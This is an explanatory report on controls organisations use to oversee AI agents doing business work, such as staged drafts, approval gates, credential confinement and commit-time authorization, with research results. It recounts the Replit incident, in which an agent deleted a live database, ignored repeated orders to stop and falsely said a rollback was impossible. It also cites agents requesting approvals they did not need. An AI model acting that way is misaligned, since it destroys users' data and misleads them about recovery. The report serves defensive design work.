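# Drafts, approvals and expiring access: how organisations hand routine work to AI agents

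## What are the controls, and what problem do they solve?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and calls software tools to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer suppliers, draft purchase orders, sort customer complaints and match bank statements against their books. Much of this work ends with sending an email, changing a figure in the ledger or moving money out of an account. Organisations usually want a say in when that happens, and four controls are common. The agent's output waits as a draft, a person approves it before it goes out, a person performs the last step, and the organisation logs the agent's access and sets it to expire.

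Companies seem to be adopting agents faster than they are developing ways to govern them. *Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before it Needs Freedom*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. Only 21% said they had a mature model for governing agents.

### From answering to acting

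A chatbot takes in text and returns text. An agent puts the same kind of model inside a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks this loop into five steps. The system collects an observation, such as a new email, retrieves relevant information it has stored, and has the model propose an action. Software then checks the proposal and executes it, which changes the outside world and the agent's memory for the next round.

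An agent usually acts by making a tool call. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments in a fixed format, such as "look up invoice, number 4417", and software outside the model runs the function and returns the result. The model only produces text, and a tool call has no effect unless the software runs it, so an organisation can put controls in that software without changing the model.

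A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent's own workspace, such as a sent email, a posted ledger entry or a payment. Looking up an invoice has no side effect. Xu sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much they can affect, with read-only queries at the low end and writes and payments at the high end. Reading can still lead to harm, since an agent that has read the payroll can quote it in an email, but the harm happens when the email is sent. A chatbot's wrong answer does damage if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's wrong side effect has already happened by the time anybody reads about it.

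The commit is the step at which a proposed change takes effect, and the commit point is the last moment when anyone can still withhold it. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, part of the manual for the company's agent product Work, says that users can press a stop button while an action is running, but that this is not guaranteed to stop it, and that they should treat an action that has reached the external system as done. After that, they can only offset the change, for instance with a refund.

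A credential lets an action pass the commit point. It is a secret or token, such as a password or access key, that a system accepts as proof of permission to act. A payment system that receives a well-formed request with a valid credential will generally pay, no matter who or what wrote it.

### One unpaid invoice

Suppose a supplier emails to ask why payment of invoice 4417, for £3,200, is two weeks late. The company's agent reads the email, looks up the invoice and finds that nobody matched it to a delivery, so it never entered a payment run. The agent then locates the warehouse receipt and writes a reply saying that the goods arrived on the 3rd and payment will follow on Friday.

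That reply goes into a drafts folder as a staged draft, which is a complete proposed change stored where someone can inspect it before it takes effect. It needs to be complete because a note that the agent intends to answer the supplier would leave out the address and the promised date, the two things most worth checking.

A clerk in accounts opens the draft, changes Friday to Monday because the next payment run is on Monday, and approves it. The mail system then sends it. This is an approval gate, a check that blocks a commit until an authorised decision is on record, after which the system carries out the action. When the action is sending a message, the gate is called a gated send. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, its target and parameters, the evidence behind it and the expected side effects. For the supplier's email, that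 would include the warehouse receipt as well as the text.

For the payment, the agent can propose adding the invoice to Monday's run, but it has no login at the bank, so the clerk signs in and releases the money. In a human-commit step like this one, a person performs the final action with their own credential, which the agent does not hold.

Finally, the agent could read the ledger only because someone had given it permission for this task, until six that evening. Such time-limited access covers a stated task and period, leaves a log of its use, and ends automatically, whereas standing access lasts until someone remembers to remove it. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, gives a much tighter example, in which an agent may read three named tables for the next ten minutes.

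### Who performs the last step

The approval gate and the human-commit step both put a person before the commit, but they differ in who holds the credential. At an approval gate, the software already holds it and acts once a person's approval is recorded. In a human-commit step, the person holds the credential and takes the action, so the agent has no power to act that an approval could release.

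Mistral's Work stops and asks the user before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected tool. The user can press "Continue" to allow that one action, "Decline" to cancel it, or "Always allow" to stop Work from asking about that function for the rest of the session. Silverlock warns that people who must approve every step start clicking by reflex, which is a good reason to offer "Always allow". But once a user has pressed it for outgoing email, Work can send any further email in that session without approval.

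The agent cannot pay the supplier's £3,200 even if the gate software has a fault or someone ticks the wrong box, because nothing it can reach holds a credential that the bank would accept. A well-built approval gate provides some of the same protection by keeping the sending credential with the component that checks approvals.

The human-commit step takes more work. The clerk has to sign in, find the payment and release it, perhaps forty times a day, and any retyping can introduce mistakes. The step proves that the clerk acted, but not that the clerk read anything. If the agent works inside the clerk's own logged-in browser, the step no longer requires a human, because the agent can use the clerk's credential too.

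Some organisations review an agent's work afterwards instead of approving it beforehand. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, lists two common alternatives to prior approval. The agent can act and then show a person the result, or it can work alone and stop when it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. Reviewing afterwards suits work that someone can still correct, such as the category on an expense claim, but it comes too late for an email that promised the wrong date.

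### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a control

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "Never send an email without approval." This does influence what the agent does, but the model receives its instructions and the supplier's email together as one body of text, so something in the email can end up working as an instruction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* identifies this mixing of instructions and data as the architectural difficulty. The safeguard can also fail without an attacker, because a model can misread what its instructions require.

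An experiment in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) suggests how much the wording of an approval rule matters. Two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, ran 24 task templates under a prompt that included the sentence "Some actions need approval." A second prompt replaced that sentence with a more exact one, which said in effect that only actions singled out by the rules or the user's request need approval. Each model ran 960 episodes under each prompt. Episodes in which an agent asked for approval it did not need fell from 278 under the first prompt to 112 under the second.

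The mistakes counted there were on the cautious side, so the figures do not measure how often an agent would skip an approval it needed, and stronger models may well behave more consistently. But the figures do show that the sentence is one more thing the model has to interpret. An approval gate does not depend on the model's interpretation, because the message cannot be sent until the approval is on record.

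*IACDM* (2026), a proposed method for AI-assisted software development, argues that a gate among people is a social convention, which the person it constrains can rush or declare satisfied. It therefore builds its gates as a state machine outside the model. For the supplier's email, that would mean a program in which a message can reach the state "sent" only from "approved". Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, describe a working version in a customer-management application. Proposed actions go into a pending list tied to one conversation, and the software carries out none of them until the user confirms.

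Silverlock's general rule is that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* offers a more practical test, which is to ask what authority an agent still has once something has misdirected the model. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, the invoice agent can still email anyone and, if it holds a bank login, pay anyone. With the four controls in place, it can only write a bad draft and read the ledger until its access expires at six.

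### Older roots

Accountants worked out much of this long before computers. Under segregation of duties, the person who enters a supplier's invoice does not also approve its payment, so fraud requires two people to collude, and the second person may catch an honest mistake. Requiring two people to approve a large payment applies the same idea to a single step. When an agent prepares work and a clerk approves it, the agent takes the preparer's role.

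Computer security has a companion rule, least privilege: every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed it in 1975 among eight design principles, alongside the two-key rule used for bank safe-deposit boxes. Its glossary also includes "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before getting access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. An approval gate is close to a prescript. According to Silverlock, agents change how quickly least privilege must be applied. A company might review its employees' permissions every quarter, but an agent may exist for only minutes, so software has to apply least privilege while the agent runs.

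The word "commit" comes from databases. A database can hold a group of changes provisionally, then either make them all permanent or discard them all. When the changes span several databases, a coordinator waits until each has signalled that it is ready before sending the command to commit.

### What each control limits

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, calls the underlying problem excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. The definition assumes that models will sometimes fail and concerns the systems around them.

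OWASP traces the problem to three causes. An agent may have tools that do more than its task needs (excessive functionality), those tools may have more access to other systems than the task needs (excessive permissions), or the agent may take high-impact actions without independent verification (excessive autonomy). OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail through a plugin that can also send mail. The developer could choose a plugin that can only read mail, connect it through a login that only permits reading, or have the user review and send each drafted message. OWASP also advises that the systems receiving the agent's requests check each one against policy, so that the model never decides whether an action is allowed.

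Security practitioners have grown more worried about excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of new material around that edition, Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert judgment and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

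The four controls map onto the three causes roughly as follows.

| Control | What it limits | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Staged draft | Functionality: the agent's tool can save a message and has no function for sending one | The reply waits in the drafts folder |
| Approval gate | Autonomy: the action needs a recorded decision | The clerk approves and the mail system sends |
| Human-commit step | Autonomy and permissions: a person acts, and the agent has no credential for the action | The clerk releases the payment from a personal login |
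| Time-limited access | Permissions: the agent can read certain records for a certain time | The right to read the ledger ends at six |

The last row fits least well. OWASP's advice on permissions is about their scope, and the idea that they should also expire when the task ends comes from work like Silverlock's. OWASP also lists logging among the measures that limit damage but don't prevent it, so the log that comes with time-limited access will help the company find a mistake only after it has happened.

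Sohail and Haider's trials suggest that tight permissions are not enough on their own. They ran 25 scenarios through their own system, once with its safety layers on and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off. The full system completed 23 tasks with no unsafe action. The stripped-down one completed 17 and twice changed the wrong record. Both changes passed the application's own checks because the user had permission to make them and the requests were well formed. The numbers are small, the researchers were testing their own design, and the improvement came not only from confirmation but also from a step that asks the user which client they mean when a search returns several. Still, any accounts department will recognise this type of error. Permission rules will not stop an agent that is allowed to draft a payment to one supplier from drafting it to another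 with nearly the same name.

So any design that uses these controls has to specify what the agent may prepare, who can make it take effect, and how long these permissions last. For invoice 4417, the agent may prepare a reply and a payment proposal, the clerk can make either take effect, and the agent loses access to the ledger at six. The clerk's approval should expire too. If the clerk approves the reply on Tuesday and the mail system sends it on Thursday, after the supplier has issued a credit note, the approval was based on a debt that has since changed.

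## How is an agent's work held back until someone commits it?

An organisation can hold back an agent's work only if its software can store the work without putting it into effect. A mail program has a drafts folder, and many accounting systems let staff save a journal entry without posting it. Most records have no equivalent. A supplier's address, for example, is one field in a database, and writing a new address replaces the old one. Staging solves this by having the agent change a copy, so the live record stays as it was until someone releases the change.

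### From the copy to the live record

Invoice 4417 went unpaid because nobody had matched it to a delivery. Suppose the agent now proposes the match. It reads the live invoice, which is at version 12, and the software gives it a copy to work on. In the copy, the agent enters the warehouse receipt number and changes the status from "unmatched" to "matched". The software then lists the differences between the copy and the live invoice. There should be two. If the agent has also changed the amount from £3,200 to £32,000, the clerk sees that change in the list even if the agent's summary leaves it out. Software has to compute the differences because a model that has made a mistake may well repeat it when it describes what it did.

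The software then runs automatic checks, which can confirm that the receipt exists, that the quantities agree and that this agent is allowed to change these two fields. If the clerk releases the change, the software writes the two values into the live invoice. If the clerk discards it, the software deletes the copy and the invoice stays at version 12.

An email draft goes through the same steps, except that a new message has no earlier version to compare it with, so the clerk has to read all of it. Software can still check the recipient's address against the supplier's record. Permission to create drafts sometimes includes permission to send them, so the organisation should confirm what the agent's mail permission covers.

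Programmers use a more developed version, the pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a shared code base. The agent edits a branch, a parallel version of the project. The hosting service shows the reviewer every line added or removed, automated tests run on the proposed version, and the reviewer merges the branch or closes the request. A later change can undo a merge, but many companies release merged code immediately, so customers may have used a faulty version for an hour before anyone removes it.

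Ordinary file systems don't hold back an agent's changes until someone commits them, so Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built one that does, YoloFS, described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. When an agent opens a file to change it, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and lets the agent edit the copy. The agent sees its edits as if they were real, so it can test a program it has just changed. YoloFS also keeps a journal of each creation, deletion and renaming. At the end of the session, it replays the journal to work out the net effect and shows the user which files would change. The user can commit the changes, abort them or leave them staged. The agent cannot commit anything, because YoloFS rejects commit requests from the agent's side.

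The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. After each command, the agent (Claude Code) received a list of the files that had changed. In 8 of the 11 tasks it recognised the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot. In the other 3 it accepted the changes. In one of these it noticed that a script had deleted the source folder but took this for a normal part of deployment. The real files survived in all 11 tasks because the changes were still in staging. Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in one.

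The study had no human reviewers, so it does not show whether a person would have rejected the 3 remaining changes. Staging did not seem to hinder ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it interrupted the user less than half as often with YoloFS.

### A whole task as one transaction

YoloFS stages files, but a business task usually also involves messages and updates to other systems. Such a task can go wrong even when every step looks normal. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a system outage. The agent reads log files that happen to contain an access key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a message to the engineers on call. The key may end up in that message, but software that checks each tool call separately would allow both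 the read and the message.

Cordon treats all the tool calls that serve one task as a single transaction. It intercepts each call just before the agent's software runs it and attaches the call to its task. It also records lineage, meaning which results the agent used to make which others. If the agent summarises a log that contains a key, then writes a message from the summary, Cordon treats the message as derived from the log even when the key no longer appears word for word. This cautious rule probably holds up some harmless messages too.

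While the task runs, its changes collect in two places. File edits, deletions and supported configuration changes go into what the researchers call shadow state, a private version that the agent can read back and Cordon can throw away. Messages, network requests and other external actions go into an outbox, where each entry lists its destination, content, lineage and authorisation. Nothing leaves the outbox until Cordon has examined the task as a whole. The researchers write the condition for a commit as follows:

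commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Transaction T may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints Cₜ, its external effects E are still held back, and Cordon can still undo its local writes W and deletions D. The constraints are what the user wants, what the agent is authorised to do and what company policy allows at t, the time of the commit. A permission that someone withdrew during the task therefore no longer counts.

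A task is valid if it follows a list of rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may reach an unauthorised destination, and text from an untrusted source may not justify a change to a sensitive file. If the task passes, Cordon moves the local changes into the real workspace and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the outbox.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support, one for each pairing of nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, including leaked secrets and mass deletions. With no protection, the agent committed a forbidden effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all of them, while defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14 before the commit, noticed 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

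That perfect score calls for some caution, because the researchers wrote the workflows around risks that show up only across several steps, which Cordon is designed to catch, and adapted the competing defences themselves. A company's real mix of tasks would suit Cordon less well. The tests on harmless work are more reassuring because they used subsets of two public benchmarks. On one, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference the researchers attribute to normal variation. On the other, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

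How much time Cordon adds depends largely on the approvals. When someone approved every risky task, the average task took 31.4 seconds, against 25.6 without Cordon. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks ran about a quarter faster than without Cordon, partly because it stopped some long, unsafe runs early. These figures imply an average wait of 12 or 13 seconds per task, but a clerk who approves drafts between meetings will take far longer.

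In a separate test of undoing changes, Cordon restored the workspace after all 15 deliberately failed runs, typically in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could then continue. The standard restore command in Git, the version-control system most programmers use, left a median of 73 differences, and none of the tasks could continue. With an additional clean-up command, Git succeeded in 12 of the 15 runs. These results apply only to local files. Once an email has left the outbox, Cordon can only record that it was sent.

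Sun, Wang and Li (2026) use the same database idea in *Agentic Transaction*. Databases promise four properties, known as ACID. A transaction happens completely or not at all (atomicity), leaves the data in a valid state (consistency), does not interfere with others running at the same time (isolation) and survives a crash once committed (durability). The researchers restate all four for agents and build a data-analysis agent around them. This agent checks whether each piece of work is likely to be right, whereas Cordon checks whether a task's effects are allowed.

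It splits a task into cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. In one validation check, a small second model measures how probable the agent's code is with and without the collected evidence in view. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent has to retry. A failed attempt disappears from the workspace and from the agent's memory.

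On 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. With a stronger model, the gap shrank to about three points. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers left failed attempts in the workspace and memory. When an accounts clerk rejects a draft, it may therefore help to clear it from the agent's notes as well as from the drafts folder. But these agents were answering questions about data files and had no payments or emails to hold back, so the results provide little evidence about controlling side effects. There was also no person deciding what to commit.

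### What can be undone after the commit

The importance of staging depends on how fully a mistaken commit can be undone. A reversible action leaves nothing behind once someone undoes it. For example, a change to a supplier's payment terms is reversible if someone restores the old terms before anyone uses the new ones. A compensable action stays in the history, but a later action can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge or a reversing entry offsets a wrong posting. An irreversible action, such as emailing a supplier, has no adequate remedy, because a second email can apologise for the first but the supplier has already read it.

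An action can move from one class to another over time. The clerk can take invoice 4417 out of Monday's payment run without any trace reaching the supplier, until the run goes to the bank. On Tuesday the company has to ask the supplier for the money back, so whether the payment is compensable depends partly on whether the supplier is honest and solvent.

The standard method for compensable work is the saga, which Chen and colleagues credit to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. Some jobs take too long, or involve too many systems, to run as one database transaction. A saga breaks such a job into smaller transactions that commit one after another, and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

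Suppose an agent handles an order for a £180 pump, the last one in the warehouse.

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the pump | Release the reservation | Succeeds |
| 2 | Charge the customer £180 | Refund £180 | Succeeds |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking | Fails: the courier does not serve the address |
| 4 | Email the delivery date | None | Never starts |

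The software now refunds the £180 and then releases the reservation on the pump. If it released the pump first, somebody else could buy it while the company still had the first customer's money. The email is the only irreversible step, so the software sends it last, once everything that can fail has succeeded.

The result is close to the starting point but not identical. The customer's statement shows a charge and a refund, and the company may have lost a card fee. Another customer who looked for the pump during those few minutes found it out of stock and perhaps bought one elsewhere. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensation gets harder when several agents work at once, since undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

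A clear refusal from the courier is easier to handle than no answer, which leaves it uncertain whether the booking exists. Trying again could create two bookings, while giving up could send a van to collect a parcel that isn't there. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and act only once. Cordon puts one on every entry in its outbox. After a crash, it won't resend an action unless there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete, and it marks doubtful cases for someone to examine.

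Someone also has to decide which action compensates for which. An earlier system, SagaLLM, prompts a language model to decide, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model may hallucinate the answer. The *Five-Plane* architecture instead includes the compensating action in the policy that permits the original one. This seems better for routine business work, where a company can specify the refund for each charge in advance.

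Researchers have paid little attention to any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any mechanism for rolling something back. The 27 include works on correcting the agent's own memory and compensating for half-finished workflows, so even fewer dealt with undoing external effects such as payments.

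The count is also rough. Two people independently coded a sample, and of the 19 works that at least one of them marked for rollback, both marked only 11. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would still be far below 269. The survey covers research, so it doesn't measure how many commercial products have an undo button. Ding and colleagues also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds after stored information goes bad, or what it costs.

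### Where staging leaks

Staging delays an agent's writes but not its reads. When an agent opens the payroll to check one name, the contents usually go to a model on another company's servers before a clerk has any draft to reject. Zhong and colleagues analysed 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks in which agents misused files. Leaked secrets made up about 17% of the harmful operations. Because a read can't be undone, YoloFS pauses the agent before a sensitive read, names the file and asks the user for permission.

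Some services have no draft state and offer only "send" or "pay". The company can hold the request in its own outbox, as Cordon does, but this works badly when a later step in the task needs the result. For example, the agent can't put a tracking number in the customer's email until the courier has accepted a booking and issued one. The task then needs a commit halfway through, and after that the company depends on compensating actions. Cordon also can't stage the effects of a tool that doesn't disclose them, so it either blocks the tool or records that the action fell outside its protection.

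Drafts can also become out of date while they wait for approval. If a colleague marks invoice 4417 as disputed while the agent's proposed match is waiting, the invoice moves from version 12 to version 13, and the software should block any change based on version 12. Pull requests are partly protected in this way, because the hosting service blocks a merge when somebody else has changed the same lines. Emails have no version number, so if a draft promises payment on Monday and the finance team then moves the payment run to Wednesday, nothing in the draft shows that it is now wrong.

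Finally, the preview may not match what happens. A person approving a computer command usually sees the command and has to guess its effects. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in their full collection. YoloFS avoids much of this problem by running the command on staged files first, so the user commits a result that already exists. An outside service can offer at most a trial run, and the exchange rate may move before the real payment, or someone may join the mailing list before the message goes out. The system therefore also has to check that the action it performs matches the one approved.

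### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose software builds apps from written requests, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. According to Fast Company, quoted on the university blog *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the database held executive contacts and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days.

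Nothing separated test data from live data. Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that the agent had direct access to live data during development, and that he had never imagined the preview and development databases would be "the same single database". He had also repeatedly told the agent to stop changing the code, eleven times in capital letters, but it kept making changes.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, while in his own post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback had worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on records he could still restore.

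Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The Stack quotes him as saying that the company began rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases over the weekend, that staging environments would follow, and that its backups allowed a one-click restore. He also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it touch their code. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

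According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and a published app uses a separate production one. To look at live data, the agent uses a read replica, an up-to-date copy that doesn't accept changes, so it can still read customers' records but can't delete them.

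## How can a system ensure that what was approved is what happens?

If the clerk approves the reply on Tuesday and the mail system sends a message on Thursday, a credit note may have been issued in the meantime, and the agent may have rewritten the text or prepared a second reply. Before sending anything, the mail system must confirm that the message is the one the clerk approved and that the approval still holds.

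A log entry recording an approval can't ensure that what was approved is what happens. The line "Alice approved, Tuesday 14:10", for example, doesn't show which version of the reply Alice read, what evidence she had or which approval rules applied that day. An auditor could find Alice and ask her, but the mail system can't. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guarded Commits* that a log describes past events and cannot authorise the next one.

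Agents make it harder to ensure that what was approved is what happens. A programmer who approved a merge on the code-hosting service GitHub used to press the merge button in their own logged-in session, so they approved the merge and carried it out with the same login. An agent's process may now hold the credential while the programmer reads the changes on another screen, so the merge can go ahead before the programmer has finished reading.

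### A record that software can check

In the guarded-commit design, the decision goes into a ledger before the action runs. The ledger is append-only, so software can add entries but can't alter or delete them. A component called the commit adapter then compares the entry with the action about to happen, and either performs the action or refuses.

The entry needs to record much more than Alice's name. When the reply reaches her, the software saves a snapshot of the evidence on her screen, which would include the draft, the invoice and the warehouse receipt. It identifies each saved item by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The entry also records Alice's identity and credentials, the time, the version of the approval policy and the version of the program that drew the screen. An auditor can later reconstruct what the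 screen showed, but not what Alice learned by phoning the warehouse.

A separate component, the transaction manager, fixes some facts when the task starts, and the agent can't change them. It notes the version of the approval policy and the point that the ledger has reached. It also fixes the plan, which lists the steps of the task and where a person must decide. At the commit, the adapter performs the action only if four conditions hold:

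1. The task went through the right approval. Suppose ordinary replies need a clerk's approval, but replies that confirm new bank details need the finance manager's. The adapter compares the steps that the task took with the plan and looks for the approval that this route requires. A clerk's approval doesn't count on the bank-details route. The list of steps comes from the software that ran them, never from the model.
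2. The approver decided under the policy version and ledger state that the transaction manager fixed at the start. If the company tightens its rules on Wednesday, a task that starts on Thursday can't rely on an approval given under Tuesday's rules.
3. The item that is about to go out is the item approved. When Alice changes Friday to Monday in the draft, the entry stores three hashes, for the agent's text, for her edit and for the result. Only the Monday version can go out, and any later change to it makes the approval invalid.
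4. If nobody made a fresh decision, the software used a permitted shortcut. A company may let software reuse an earlier decision or let a rule release low-risk items. Reuse requires the same policy version, a matching context and proof that the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. The software then writes a new entry that points back to the original decision. A rule has to pass the checks that the policy declares for it.

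If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the action, and the software either checks the plan again or looks for a valid decision, usually by asking a person. The adapter can use a decision only once per task. If it retries, it uses an idempotency key derived from the ledger entry, so one approval doesn't produce two emails.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have tested parts of the design but have not deployed it. They generated 999 artificial plans. Some had no approval, the wrong type of approval, or approval on only some routes. Their checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. But they wrote the plans and chose the faults themselves, so the test shows that the algorithm catches those faults, not how hard the system would be to bypass in a real company. They also replayed 271,035 past decisions, mainly to see how often a shortcut would have agreed with the person.

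None of the existing tools that were compared with the design combined all four checks without extra configuration. GitHub's branch protection, for example, ties an approval to the state of the code, but it doesn't freeze the policy version or the evidence the reviewer saw.

The four conditions establish that a valid approval covers the action, but not that the approval was a good decision. If Alice approves a payment to the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers, the adapter will pay the wrong supplier and the ledger will record how it happened. The design also allows only one approver at each gate, so a company that requires two signatures on large payments would have to extend it.

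### Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach

All of this depends on credential confinement, which means the component that checks approvals holds the credential for the consequential action and the agent can't access that credential. If the agent also has the mail password, it can send the reply without going through the adapter. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, coding assistants on a programmer's own machine usually run commands with the programmer's credentials within reach, so a company would have to change this setup before a guarded commit could protect anything.

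The researchers describe three ways to confine a credential. The transaction manager can create a short-lived token that is valid for one task, one action and one version of the document, and give it only to the adapter. The company can configure its network so that the agent's computer has no connection to the bank or mail server and every request passes through a proxy that checks for an approval. Or the operating system can run the agent's tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can't read the credential and can only submit a request. A company can combine the three, but it has to make sure no other route to the action remains.

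Someone who controls a confined agent can stop work from being committed but can't forge an approval. The company must instead trust the transaction manager, the plan checker, the ledger and the adapter, because anyone who controls one of them can defeat the whole arrangement. These components are ordinary software with fixed rules, which a company can test far more thoroughly than it can test a language model.

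Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes a smaller case. A hypothetical employee, Emily, asks an assistant for permission to view a customer dashboard. The assistant can check whether she has access and file a request, but only a separate provisioning service holds the credential that can change her access. After a manager approves the request, this service takes the account, the dashboard and the level of access from the approval record and ignores any description of them from the assistant.

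The service also checks that Emily is still eligible and that the manager still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has moved to another customer's account since she asked, the service stops and passes the case to a person. Vuppala offers no measurements, but his example adds to the four conditions a fresh check of outside circumstances just before acting.

### What must still be true at the commit

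Suppose the supplier issues its credit note on Wednesday. The reply that Alice approved hasn't changed, so its hash still matches, and the task starts and finishes under Tuesday's policy. None of the four conditions requires the adapter to check the invoice again, so the mail system sends a promise to pay £3,200, which the company no longer owes in full.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a check called commit-time authorization. It covers five kinds of evidence, and any that the policy requires must be valid when the change takes effect.

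| Evidence | What the system checks | For the supplier's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval exists for this exact action | Alice approved the reply and nobody has withdrawn her approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval are still current | Invoice 4417 is at the version Alice saw |
| Dependency | Earlier steps have finished | The match between invoice and receipt is in the ledger |
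| Binding | The request is the action that the approval names | The recipient and the text are the same |
| Eligibility | This route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task |

Every policy must require the grant and the binding, but it can omit the others where they don't matter. The credit note relies on the premise, because issuing a credit note changes the invoice's version number.

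The system that makes the change has to check the evidence of approval and write the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, somebody could revoke the approval between the check and the write. A database can do this by locking the record. When one system keeps the approvals and another keeps the records, neither can lock both, so the approval system issues an expiring, single-use reservation instead.

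Several systems usually supply the evidence. An approval service records which approvals are live, and a ticketing system records which version of a customer's ticket is current. Even if each system reports its own records correctly, the combination can be wrong. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a ticket that an agent is trying to update.

| | Ticket version when someone gave it | Is the approval live? | Is that version current? |
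|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes | No, the ticket is now at version 8 |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No, someone revoked it | Yes |

A careless check tests separately whether there is a live approval for the change and whether the evidence includes an approval given at the current version, version 8. Approval 3 meets the first condition and approval 4 meets the second, so the check lets the change through. But nobody currently approves of changing the ticket as it now stands, because the person behind approval 3 never saw version 8 and the person behind approval 4 has changed their mind.

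The mistake lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. The careless check tests

∀ kind of evidence, ∃ approval that supplies it

while commit-time authorization tests

∃ approval that supplies every kind of evidence.

The ticket meets the first condition but fails the second. The system enforces the second condition by requiring each piece of evidence to carry an identifier for the approval it belongs to, and by rejecting any set with mixed identifiers. However, a stale approval does not invalidate a good one. If nobody had revoked approval 4, it would satisfy the test alone, and the update could go ahead even though approval 3 is out of date.

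Santos-Grueiro tested this kind of mixing only in cases built for the purpose, so how often it happens in practice is unknown. He also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that any change the system accepts has a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires a version check, that every change goes through the protected system, and that the systems supplying evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier.

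The company still has to decide which facts count as premises. The check misses any relevant fact that nobody lists, and it refuses harmless work if the list is too broad. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the policy tied each approval to the version number of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent never read still made the approval stale. This caused four refusals for one model and three for each of the other four. In another test, the check refused nine harmless changes when it used counters for the whole service, and allowed all nine when it used only the facts relevant to each change.

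### What agents do when an approval is withdrawn

The gap has appeared in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected published security advisories about three agent products, all describing faults that have since been fixed. In 12 advisories, an approval did not cover the action the product carried out, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In 5, an approval remained valid after the facts it depended on had changed. The advisories don't show how common such faults are.

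He tested five models to see how agents behave. Three came from leading companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), one was the mid-sized open model Gemma 4 31B, and one was the small, older Qwen2.5-7B.

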